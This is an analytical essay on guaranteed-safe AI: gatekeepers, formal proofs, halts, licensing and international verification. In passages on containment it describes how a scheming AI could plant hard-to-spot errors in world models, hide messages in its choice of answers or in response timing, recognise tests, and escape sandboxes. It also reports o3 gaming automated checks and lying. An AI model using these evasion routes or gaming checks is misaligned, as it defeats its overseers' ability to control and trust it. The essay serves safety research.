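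A guarantee could provide evidence of safety that a track record can't. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* argues that testing will be too unreliable to certify AI systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience, and proposes basing certification on proof instead. The United States and China could each check the same proof with their own software, so neither would have to trust the other's experts. The treaty could allow a system once both countries had approved its world model and specification and both checkers had accepted the proof.

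Doubts about feasibility matter less under a halt, because it could last decades. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues for extreme scepticism that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats, but only in the near term. The treaty would also leave existing AI models in use, and these can already write some proofs about software. The harder question is whether more time would ever produce an adequate model of people, economies and living things. If it didn't, the halt could be lifted only for systems in well-understood settings such as power grids, and the ban on general superintelligence would stay.

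MIRI's own researchers don't propose proof as the way to end a halt. *If Anyone Builds It* agrees that humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI but recommends first investing in making adults more intelligent, though a person can support a halt without accepting that recommendation. A halt could also be combined with guaranteed-safe AI. States could halt first, use the time to develop guarantees, and then allow gated systems one kind at a time.

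### What inspectors would have to check

The two plans can be compared by what inspectors would need to confirm under each.

| Item | Under a halt | Under universal gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Every cluster above the limit | Every machine that could run a dangerous model |
| Use of chips | Nobody is doing a large training run | Every dangerous system acts only through its gatekeeper |
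| Existing models | Little, while none of them is dangerous | Nobody has an uncontrolled copy of a dangerous model |
| Paperwork | Code and data for medium-sized training runs | The world model, specification and proof for each system |
| Research | Nobody is working on stronger or much cheaper general AI | Nobody is making ungated AI cheap enough to build in secret |
| Countries outside the agreement | They aren't training dangerous AI | They aren't training it, stealing it or running it ungated |

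The largest difference is in the second row. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by requiring slow cables. There is no such simple physical sign that all of an AI's actions pass through a gatekeeper, so inspectors would need continuous access to systems in companies, government offices and perhaps armed forces. Scher and colleagues judge it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is a particular difficulty even for a halt.

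Proof certificates make part of an inspector's work easier. An inspector can check a certificate without seeing the AI that produced it, which protects commercial and military secrets better than handing over training code and data. But inspectors still have to look for undeclared systems, which requires the same chip tracking that a halt would.

Gatekeeping seems to have an advantage over a halt because it doesn't require a ban on research that improves AI, but most of this advantage disappears over a long wait. If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold over the ten years that Dalrymple's plan might take. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need less than 2 × 10²¹, which sixteen H100s could supply in little more than a day. The trend may well slow, but if it doesn't, universal gatekeeping would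 also need limits on research, or defences that were ready much sooner.

Inspectors would therefore have a harder job under universal gatekeeping than under a halt, but governments would have to give up more under a halt. If verification is the main obstacle, MIRI is right that a world able to manage universal gatekeeping could manage a halt more easily. If willingness is the main obstacle, rivals might accept gatekeepers but refuse a halt. Scher and colleagues say their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but that the political will is missing, which suggests willingness is the bigger problem.

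The halt also becomes harder to verify as existing models improve. The draft assumes that running them isn't dangerous enough to need close control, but that judgement was about the models of August 2025. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must also control how people run it, using more invasive measures. Under a late halt, inspectors would have many of the same tasks as under universal gatekeeping.

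## How hard alignment must be for the approach to be worth its cost

A halt makes sense if nobody can make powerful AI safe, and ordinary training and testing make sense if developers can do so easily. Supporters of gatekeepers intend their approach for the cases in between. The first half of the charge is that this approach is worthwhile only if alignment is hard. Whether that is a serious limitation depends on how many cases lie in between and how much people would have to give up for the protection.

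### The critical period

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Dalrymple divided AI development into three phases. In the present phase, the main danger is misuse, and developers can respond by monitoring users and making models harder to trick. In the last phase, the endgame, AI is so capable that it would be hubris to think anyone could contain it, because it might discover a scientific principle that defeats the containment before anyone could shut it down. People would then need what he calls ambitious alignment, meaning an AI that behaves well in any situation.

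He designed Safeguarded AI for the critical period between them. An AI in this period is too dangerous to connect to the internet, where it might release unstoppable malware, or even to talk to, because it might be extremely persuasive. But people could still contain it if they tried. The value of a gatekeeper therefore depends on containment as well as alignment.

| Does the AI reliably do what its developers intend? | Can people contain it? | What a gatekeeper adds |
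|---|---|---|
| Yes, and they can show it | Yes or no | Protection against accidents and intruders |
| Perhaps, but nobody can tell | Yes | A way to use the AI before anyone finds out |
| No | Yes | The main protection |
| No | No | Very little |

The approach is most useful in the third row and fails in the fourth, which is the hardest case. So the charge is slightly wrong about what supporters assume. Their case requires alignment to be unreliable, but it also requires the AI to be weak enough for a well-built container to hold it.

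Dalrymple estimated that the critical period, between an AI much smarter than the top humans and one smarter than all of humanity working at 100 times normal speed, would last six or seven years. He assumed that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, and he estimated that getting from the first AI to the second would take six or seven tenfold increases. He also recommended "radical uncertainty" about such predictions.

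The ARIA model allows ten years for building defences. Unless that work starts well before the critical period, the endgame arrives first. To spread 6.5 factors of ten over ten years, developers would have to hold growth to about 4.5-fold a year instead of tenfold. The approach would then still depend on coordination, because even if every developer used gatekeepers, they would have to agree to slow down.

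He has since become more optimistic about containment. In the Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he said people could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for at least another 20 or 30 years. This rests on his judgement that new physics is a long way off, which nobody can test yet. The containers don't exist yet. He expects them to come from the work laboratories are already doing to secure themselves against spies, but he says the highest of RAND's five security levels is still out of reach with current technology.

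### How much alignment the approach needs

Tegmark and Omohundro's case depends the least on alignment being hard. They call provable safety the only path that "guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and they would require proofs even from AI systems whose workings nobody understands. A false proof fails the check no matter who wrote it, so the AI could be completely misaligned. Their claim that this is the only path is nearly true by definition, because they use "guarantee" to mean a proof. Other methods might still make AI safe, but we would be less sure that they had.

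Ammann's revised thesis is more cautious. It leaves open how well alignment methods will carry over to much more capable AI, and whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". Ammann expects AI agents to speed up the work greatly without anyone having to trust them blindly, but she writes that the size of the gain still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The models would therefore have to stay steerable for about three years after the programme ends, while other people build on its tools.

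The dependence comes from the world model and the specification. A small program can check a proof, but no program can check whether a model matches reality or whether a specification covers what people care about. Suppose an AI drafts a model of a power grid and leaves out that two transmission lines hang from the same pylons, so one storm can bring down both. Every proof about that model may be valid, and the grid can still fail. The AI might leave this out by accident or, if it is scheming, on purpose.

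Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that people should not fully automate this work for that reason. She wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts, and she wants models that people can read. Dalrymple proposed on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that only AI at roughly the present level should help with specifications, and that teams of people should approve every small piece. He compared this to large software companies, where he said three people approve each change. He would also use language models to search for outcomes that satisfy the specification but would distress people.

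Human review works much better against mistakes than against sabotage. As an invented example, suppose three reviewers each independently spot 90% of errors. All three miss a given error one time in a thousand, so if the model contains ten errors, the chance that any survives is about 1%. A scheming AI would choose errors that are hard to see. If each reviewer spots only half of those, the chance that at least one of the ten survives is 74%.

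The approach therefore needs weaker AI systems that people can steer, at a time when they can't trust the strongest ones. This is plausible, since today's AI systems already do useful work, but it gets harder to maintain as the models of the world grow. Ammann hopes that a small human team will be able to steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents, and the less of the work people read themselves, the more they rely on the agents' good behaviour.

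### Why a guarantee can pay even if alignment is fairly easy

About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% a decade. Bridges have no goals, so none of this was an alignment problem. The engineers needed theory because they could not learn enough by building bridges and waiting. (They did not need formal proofs, so the example supports theory in general more than it supports gatekeepers.)

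Testing runs into the same difficulty whenever the acceptable risk is small. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would pass the test 37% of the time. For the grid controller in the first section, whose daily risk must stay below 1 in 10,000, an operator who wanted 95% confidence from testing alone would need about 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years. A simulation would be faster, but it relies on a world model just as a proof does. And if an AI can recognise a test and behave well during it, more testing doesn't help.

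An operator of critical machinery has reason to want a guarantee even if the AI is probably aligned, but this only justifies verifying that machinery. Keeping the world's most powerful AI in sealed containers for ten years would require a stronger reason, because the world would give up far more.

### What the guarantee costs

The approach would cause delay, rule out work that nobody can specify precisely enough to verify, and possibly worsen performance on the rest.

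Dalrymple has given several figures for the share of AI's benefits that the gated systems could provide. A chart in his ARIA thesis shows that, after a successful programme, they would earn 20% of what unconstrained AI would. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he used 15% of the economy as an illustration. In the later Cognitive Revolution interview, he estimated 5–12% of GDP. These figures aren't measurements and don't describe quite the same quantity, but the most recent is the lowest.

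The share is small because each problem must have a single right answer, so that the AI can't hide a message in its choice, and few jobs fit this format. Dalrymple's example is designing a mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would meet those requirements, so people would add perhaps 50 tie-breakers in order of priority, such as the smoothest shape, until only one design was best. The AI could then only give the right answer or withhold it, which conveys one bit of information. Through its answers to a thousand questions, it could send at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. A commenter on Ammann's post pointed out that the AI might also signal by answering some questions faster than others. Dalrymple accepts that the method can't produce AI workers able to step into an ordinary office job.

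There is much less evidence about performance. Dalrymple planned to train a controller for a complex system, prove bounds on its risk, and show in simulation that it performed better and withstood shocks better than controllers without such proofs. ARIA cancelled the £18m of machine learning work that included this plan. Ammann's revised thesis includes no measurement of lost performance. The only estimate is Dalrymple's guess on the podcast that the initial training would cost about the same and the later training might be cheaper, because a formal verifier can supply feedback on engineering problems as fast as computers can run it. He thought the biggest drawback for an AI company would be having to change its business, offering many specialised tools instead of one product for everybody.

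Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that developers can spread the cost over many systems, while they would have to repeat thorough tests for every new model. Suppose that a world model and specification for the grid cost £10m, that verifying each new controller costs £0.5m, and that testing each one thoroughly costs £2m. Verification then becomes cheaper overall from the seventh controller. But the grid also changes, so someone has to keep paying to update the world model.

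In Dalrymple's game, performance matters much less than delay. If gated systems earned 12% during a ten-year wait, the longest in his latest range, gating would be worth it for a player whose rival gates if ungated AI had a risk of catastrophe above about 36%. If verified systems performed only half as well and earned 6%, the threshold would rise to about 38%. If the wait were five years, it would fall to about 21%. Critics who expect verified controllers to be slow or clumsy are therefore objecting to one of the smaller drawbacks.

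A government would also value ordinary life during the wait, which the model leaves out. Suppose a government could choose for the whole world between releasing ungated AI now and waiting ten years behind gatekeepers. The table shows the lowest value of a year of waiting, relative to a year of unconstrained AI, that would make the wait worthwhile. It uses Dalrymple's discount rate and his 0.6% risk for gated systems.

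| Risk of catastrophe from ungated AI | Value that a year of waiting must have |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 40% | 2% |

Someone who thinks unconstrained AI would make life ten times better should wait only if the risk is nearly 40% or more. Someone who thinks it would make life a quarter better, so that a year of waiting is worth 80% of a year with AI, should wait even at a 10% risk. So how hard alignment must be to justify the approach depends as much on what people expect from AI as on the danger. Enthusiasts who also think alignment is fairly easy have no reason to accept the approach, while people who expect modest benefits might accept it at risks many would call low.

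The cost also depends on what companies would otherwise do. In January 2025, Dalrymple pointed out that the leading companies had mostly committed to stopping if their models reached a critical level of danger and they had no way to make them safe. Gated systems would earn something, while a company that had stopped would earn nothing from the dangerous model, so the approach has no cost compared with stopping. He recognised that listeners might doubt whether the companies would stop. If they wouldn't, the approach should be compared with ungated AI instead.

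### Narrow domains and dangerous AI

Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite narrow systems to show that guarantees are feasible and powerful general AI to show that they are important. Dalrymple's design connects the two better than this suggests. The dangerous AI is kept in a sealed container and people only ask it questions about closed domains, so nobody has to model the AI or everything it might do in the world. Ammann adds in her post that developers could use the same workflow to build narrow systems for many domains. But even then the workflow covers perhaps 5–12% of GDP. If a company sells the same AI as a general assistant for everything else, it has released an ungated system, and the guarantees on its grid controllers don't protect anybody from it. So the objection depends on whether companies would give up the other uses.

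It applies more directly to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write that people can model "physical, digital, and social systems" precisely. Ammann claims less, limiting the approach to well-understood domains without chaotic dynamics.

Even in well-understood domains, the world model may be wrong. Andrew Dickson writes that any guarantee will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. He also argues that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on the world's initial state.

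Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps more. For example, it might allow for any temperature below 50 degrees instead of predicting the exact value. A guarantee that holds for all those temperatures also holds for the real one, so nobody needs to know the starting conditions precisely.

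This answers Dickson's point about starting conditions, but a more cautious model leaves the controller less energy to trade. Suppose the grid's batteries hold 10 units of energy and the evening peak usually takes 6. If the model allows for a peak of up to 7, the gatekeeper keeps 7 in reserve, and the controller can trade the other 3. If it allows for up to 9, the controller can trade only 1. If it allows for 11, the gatekeeper blocks every plan. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this is how the method would fail. He calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can produce approximations that are both sound and informative enough to be useful.

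That objection is too strong for electricity demand, where operators have decades of data, but it is serious for human behaviour. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. One suggested answer was to assume that people are safe as long as the AI can send them no more than a certain number of bits, though nobody knows what number is safe.

Wider margins can't close another gap in the reply. A model can allow for any value of a quantity it includes, but not for something its builders never thought of, such as the short circuit in Dickson's example. Ammann relies on monitoring for this. If the real grid starts to depart from the model, the backup controller takes over. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks that, so Hatfield-Dodds, who likes monitoring, is wrong to say it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.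 However, monitoring comes too late for a sudden failure.

Misalignment makes such gaps more dangerous. The first section's calculation, in which the model is wrong with a probability of at most one in a million at each step, holds only if that limit applies whatever the controller does. A controller that isn't looking for gaps will rarely meet one, but an AI that is trying to cause harm will look for them. Dalrymple said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that if the specification relied on one exact set of probabilities, the AI in the box could exploit the difference between those probabilities and reality. He therefore wants models that also cover uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. If alignment is harder, guarantees are more necessary, but the models also have to meet a higher standard.

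Dalrymple's best argument that people can check the world model is that scientific theories are simpler than the things engineers build. He and his colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. An AI's design for a power grid might be too complicated for anyone to follow, but the proof that it works would rest on physical laws that scientists could check. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he added that the model doesn't have to forecast the weather years ahead, only support claims such as that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He thinks that auditing a model on the scale of a civilisation might take hundreds of thousands of scientists. The argument is convincing for machines and weather, but it doesn't extend to customers, voters or employees, whose behaviour doesn't follow from a few laws.

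### Signs from current models

Dalrymple, who did the most to design the approach, now thinks alignment is going well, so he no longer accepts the approach's first assumption, that alignment is hard. In the same interview, he expected a lot of aligned AI as well as some rogue AI, and he put the chance of catastrophe below 5%. In his own ARIA model, players with those beliefs would race. He now sees the verification tools as a way for aligned AI systems to prove things to one another and join forces against rogue ones.

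His evidence is hard to assess. According to the episode's notes, it comes largely from long conversations in which he judges whether a model is wise, and he calls it "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". He also argues that misaligned products don't sell. That is true of faults that customers notice, but a model that behaved well until it had a chance to do harm would still sell.

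The notes also record less encouraging behaviour. Dalrymple calls OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar and blames training that rewarded it for satisfying automatic checks, which it learned to game. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses, found Anthropic's Claude "ruthless" in that role. Dalrymple attributes this to a training technique that taught Claude to treat evaluations as games in which breaking rules is fine. If he is right, an ordinary training decision changed a leading model's behaviour in a way its developer didn't intend. This is a reason not to assume that models will stay steerable until 2030 just because they are steerable now.

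His explanation of o3 also raises a problem for his original plan, in which a formal verifier would supply much of the training. A sound proof checker is much harder to fool than an ordinary test, so the AI might not learn to cheat it, but the AI could still learn to satisfy specifications in ways people didn't want. This is tolerable while the container holds, but it would be a bad way to prepare for the endgame.

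Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, worried about AI that betrays its user in one long task out of a thousand. A company that gave such an AI 50 of these tasks a day would be betrayed every 20 days on average. Dalrymple's answer is to divide the work among many different AI systems, so that no single one can do much damage. This works if the systems fail independently, but those that share training methods may not. The AI agents that escaped from sandboxes in 2026 are evidence against relying on either alignment or ordinary containment. Those sandboxes were conventional software, so the escapes did not test a verified container.

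Together these cases best fit the second row of the first table, where alignment may be good but nobody can tell whether it is good enough. They give operators of dangerous machinery a reason to want proofs, but they don't establish a risk near the 36% at which Dalrymple's players would accept a ten-year wait. Much of the evidence comes from simulations and one man's impressions.

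## Whether a licence could require proof of safety

Companies that run dangerous machinery may pay for safety guarantees without being required to. Companies that sell general-purpose AI have less reason to, so some supporters want governments to require guarantees. Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues argue that anyone who develops a system above some threshold of risk or capability should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in its safety.

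A licence that required proof of safety would reverse the usual arrangement. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, object that companies' voluntary safety policies treat a model as safe until testers find something dangerous in it. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for powerful AI. In that case, a company can go ahead if testers have to show danger, but not if it has to show safety itself.

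The proposals differ in how much evidence they would require. Many ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this format partly because developers can use whatever methods suit their system, so a proof could be one part of the argument. *Affirmative safety* (2024) goes further and suggests that regulators could require formal verification. If researchers found a way to build powerful AI with mathematical guarantees, it would probably be slower or more expensive than the alternatives, so governments might have to make it compulsory above a certain level of capability. A commenter in the online discussion *Reframing the burden of proof* expects that, in practice, a company would only report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model without finding a problem.

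A law that required a real proof of safety would ban any system for which nobody could write one. A licence this strict would therefore be close to the halt that MIRI wants, except that developers could end the ban on their own system by supplying the proof.

### Aguirre's caps and tiers

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes banning the largest systems and licensing the rest. His chapter *How to not build AGI* would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or running one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By his rough conversion, the second limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips, which would take about four months to reach the training limit. He set the training limit above anything developers had used at the time, and it is a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

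Developers could try to avoid a cap by training a small model on the output of a large one. Aguirre's *Appendixes* would prevent this by counting the large model's training towards the small model's total. Like MIRI's limits, a fixed cap would still become less effective as training methods improved. An international agency could therefore lower the cap, or raise it if that became safe. Aguirre suggests "the level of provable safety guarantees" as the standard for raising it.

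Below the caps, the rules depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) uses the same tiers but requires different evidence. The table shows what each version requires before deployment.

| Tier | Systems | Aguirre | Future of Life Institute |
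|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | A safety case that limits the risk of major harm, plus independent audits | An approved assessment that limits the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and meeting further specifications | Formal verification that the system meets its specifications |
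| 4 | Above either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

Both versions also require developers to register tier 2 systems before training them and to get a safety plan approved before training a tier 3 system. Aguirre wants no exemption for open-weight models, and says regulators should assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Regulators would then give no credit for a software gatekeeper wrapped around a published model.

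Only the Future of Life Institute explicitly demands a formal proof, and only in tier 3. Its list of things to verify includes cybersecurity, a kill switch that nobody can remove and resistance to malicious use. Aguirre's list for the same tier adds alignment with human values, but he doesn't say that developers must prove it formally. In *Engineering the future*, he defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. A proof is one possible reason, and he calls extending proofs to powerful AI "a very ambitious program".

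The institute also wants proof that a tier 3 system will never resist being turned off. This is much harder to prove than what Dalrymple's design requires, because it concerns the AI's behaviour, while his gatekeeper checks only what comes out of the container. The two plans could also conflict legally. Dalrymple wants to run the most powerful AI in a sealed environment, but if training it took more than 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's cap would forbid it until governments agreed to lift the limit.

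Aguirre would use liability to encourage guarantees while governments prepare the licences, which could take years. The EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had not been careless. They would face only ordinary liability if they showed that a system was provably safe or that its expected harm was negligible. This would give companies a financial reason to seek a proof before any regulator demanded one. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks.

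### One developer for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes licensing only one developer of advanced AI. An international consortium would do the work in a highly secure facility, and its member states would forbid everyone else from training models above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop until researchers found something new. The proposal leaves aside whether states would agree to this.

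Miotti and Wasil add a second, lower limit, called the danger threshold. Companies could train models between the two limits only after convincing a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. They call this "gating critical experiments". Evidence must come before training because a model may become dangerous before anyone releases it.

They suggest that a company might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model can't deceive people on its own initiative, and that getting round its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. They offer these as examples, and admit that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". The cost of getting round the safeguards is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is an estimate of what attackers can do now, and a single new trick could invalidate it.

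A consortium would solve the problem of universal adoption because there would be only one developer to persuade, but it would need very strict enforcement against everybody else. In Miotti and Wasil's version, MAGIC would also set the limits and certify national regulators while building AI itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting and regulating nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. Proof certificates would help because member governments could check the consortium's claims without seeing its research. Hausenloy and colleagues want that research vetted before it is shared, even with member states.

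### An application for a licence

Suppose a company applies to run an AI controller for the batteries on a regional electricity grid. The controller is autonomous and better than human operators at one narrow job, so it falls in tier 2.

The company writes the world model, because it has to show that the system is safe. But it also has a reason to leave out rare failures that would make the proof harder. Dalrymple and colleagues note that in other safety-critical industries developers must state their assumptions, which regulators can challenge. They grade world models from 0 to 5, and the regulator might insist on level 3, at which human experts have audited the whole model. Nobody can predict customers' behaviour exactly, so the model would over-approximate it.

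The regulator could instead publish one model of the national grid and make every applicant use it. This would save money and make the proofs comparable. But anything missing from the shared model would be missing from every company's proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a yearly limit on how often harms of each size may happen. Suppose parliament allows controllers of this kind to cause a deadly blackout somewhere in the country once in 1,000 years. If twenty regions use them, each region's share of that limit is one blackout in 20,000 years. A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year, so the average risk per step must stay below about 1 in 2.1 billion.

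The proof covers only failures within the model, so suppose the regulator reserves half of the permitted risk for errors in the model. It must then believe that such errors would cause a deadly blackout less than once in 40,000 years. Showing this from experience with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 years without a blackout. If monitoring and the backup controller could handle 99 out of 100 errors, 1,200 years would be enough, or 60 years with all twenty regions running at once. The regulator would therefore have to rely on engineers' judgement for half of the permitted risk.

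The engineers also need to be independent and well informed. *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that AI developers will have more power and resources than independent auditors, and that many of the best tests will come from the developers' own laboratories. This is a serious problem for assessing the inner workings of a new general AI, but less of one for power grids, which plenty of engineers outside AI companies understand.

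*When the grid departs from the model.* Suppose a new data centre pushes evening demand above the highest level in the model. A monitor detects this, the backup controller takes over, and the company has to correct the model and prove the bound again. The licence should also specify how sensitive the monitor must be, because the company would want a less sensitive one to reduce false alarms. One false alarm in every 10,000 steps would switch the grid to its expensive backup about ten times a year. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. This wouldn't make the model more accurate, but someone would have to check it regularly.

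The company then applies for a second licence, for the general AI that designed the controller. This AI falls into tier 3, and the company needs approval before training it, when there is no finished system to prove anything about. It could offer guarantees about the container and the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues think it will be possible fairly soon to make chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time, or that someone can switch off remotely. But nobody could write a world model covering everything malicious users might do with a general AI. For risks where numerical estimates are too uncertain, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends systematically analysing possible scenarios instead. A regulator that followed this sensible advice would have stronger evidence for the battery controller than for the much more dangerous AI that designed it.

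### Reactors and aircraft

Supporters of licensing often point to industries that already have numerical targets for risk, but some of their figures are inaccurate. The Future of Life Institute writes that American nuclear plants must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for serious damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 a year, and one in a million is its goal for a large release of radioactivity from a new reactor. Miotti and Wasil write that a reactor must have less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks nearby. The commission's goal is for a plant to add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of fatal cancer for people nearby. The commission uses these numbers to guide its judgement, and applicants must also follow detailed engineering rules.

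Nuclear regulators can compare such estimates with experience. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down, or roughly one per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of them were older designs, so this rate doesn't show that a modern reactor misses the target, but engineers can learn from the meltdowns. AI developers have no similar record of catastrophes, and one catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it.

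Aviation has an even stricter target. A failure that would prevent an airliner from landing safely should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. But regulators don't apply this number to software errors, because no test could establish such a low rate. Instead, they check how rigorously the manufacturer specified, wrote and tested the code, and they accept formal proofs as part of the evidence. This is a precedent for accepting proofs about software, but not for estimating how often a neural network will misbehave.

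The 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly if the flight control software pushed the nose down by mistake. The assumption was wrong, and the regulator, which had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, did not catch it. Even a valid proof based on the same assumption would not have prevented the crashes.

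### What current laws ask for

Three of the main laws on advanced AI require much less than a guarantee of safety. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the EU AI Act bases duties for the most powerful general-purpose models on computing thresholds and assessments of capability, not only on how people use them. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, including by trying to attack it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't have to show that the probability of harm is below a set level.

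California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophe partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage, from a single incident. But it sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, and developers don't need the state's permission to train or release a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

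None of the three laws requires a quantitative guarantee or a formal proof. They mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk and then do what they described. Regulators could still use the published frameworks to learn what a stricter licence might reasonably require. Aguirre criticises the EU law for exempting military AI, being hard to enforce against American companies, and at most restricting the use of dangerous systems in Europe without preventing anyone from building them.

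### Developers who move abroad

A country that required proof would risk developers leaving. Aguirre writes that a developer can generally get round a local ban by moving, so he wants the computing caps to be international.

A country can reduce the incentive to leave by licensing sales as well as development. Aguirre's tiers partly do this, since a system needs approval wherever people can use it. Suppose a company expects to earn £30bn a year from a new model, verification would delay its release by a year, and moving abroad would cost £2bn. If countries that account for 60% of its sales required a licence wherever the model was built, the company could still earn £12bn during that year by moving, six times the cost of the move. It would stay only if countries with the same rule made up more than about 93% of its market.

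Controlling sales also would not stop a company or an army from using a dangerous AI internally, and a catastrophe in one country could still reach the others.

In the earlier example of five developers, suppose a country that is home to three of them makes gatekeepers compulsory. If each ungated system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk falls from 41% to 20%. If one of the three moves abroad and drops its gatekeeper, the risk is 28%, so the licence still helps a good deal. If each ungated system has a 50% chance, the licence lowers the risk from 97% to 75%, or to 88% if one developer leaves. But if only the first powerful system matters, a licence that delays the country's three developers until one of the other two builds it achieves nothing. The commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* worries that strict rules might stop a responsible developer from being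 first and leave the lead to a less responsible one.

The Future of Life Institute replies that an uncontrollable AI would threaten the country that built it more than any adversary could, so a country that overtook its rivals by building one would gain no lasting advantage. This is a good answer for governments that believe it, but a government that thinks alignment is fairly easy would see a strict licence abroad as a chance to get ahead.

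Countries that produce chips have another way to reach developers who leave. Hausenloy and colleagues want the members of MAGIC to deny advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to countries that stay out or break the rules. Aguirre's plan starts with the United States asking companies that are based there, do business there or use chips made there to pause training above his cap. The United States would tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't take similar steps.

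That threat resembles the one that supports cooperation in Dalrymple's game, where each side holds back because the other would start racing if it didn't. It works only if each government can see whether developers in other countries are following the rules.

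## Whether rivals could check each other's guarantees

In a stag hunt, a government that is willing to use gatekeepers mainly needs evidence that its rivals use them too. In Dalrymple's ARIA model, a government with a single rival has to be at least 57% sure that the rival does. Suppose it starts out 40% sure, and its inspectors always clear an honest rival but miss some cheats. If they catch half of all cheats and the rival passes, the government can be 57% sure, so a mediocre inspection is enough. With four rivals and the same starting confidence in each, the government has to be about 87% sure of each, and its inspectors have to catch 90% of cheats. With eleven, they have to catch nearly 97%.

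### What a proof certificate establishes

Checking a certificate takes little computation. If an American company sent the Chinese government the certificate for its grid controller, Chinese engineers could check it with software they had written themselves.

Dalrymple's design makes it harder for rivals to check a proof, because he doesn't want proofs to leave the sealed container. A theorem can have many proofs, and the AI could hide a message in its choice of one. The checker therefore has to run inside, where rivals can't see whether someone has corrupted it. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Dalrymple suggested encrypting the proof and sending copies to five other clusters around the world. Each would run a different proof checker in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and would then destroy its copy. If rival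 governments each hosted a cluster, none would have to rely on a checker written by another, but all would have to trust the enclaves.

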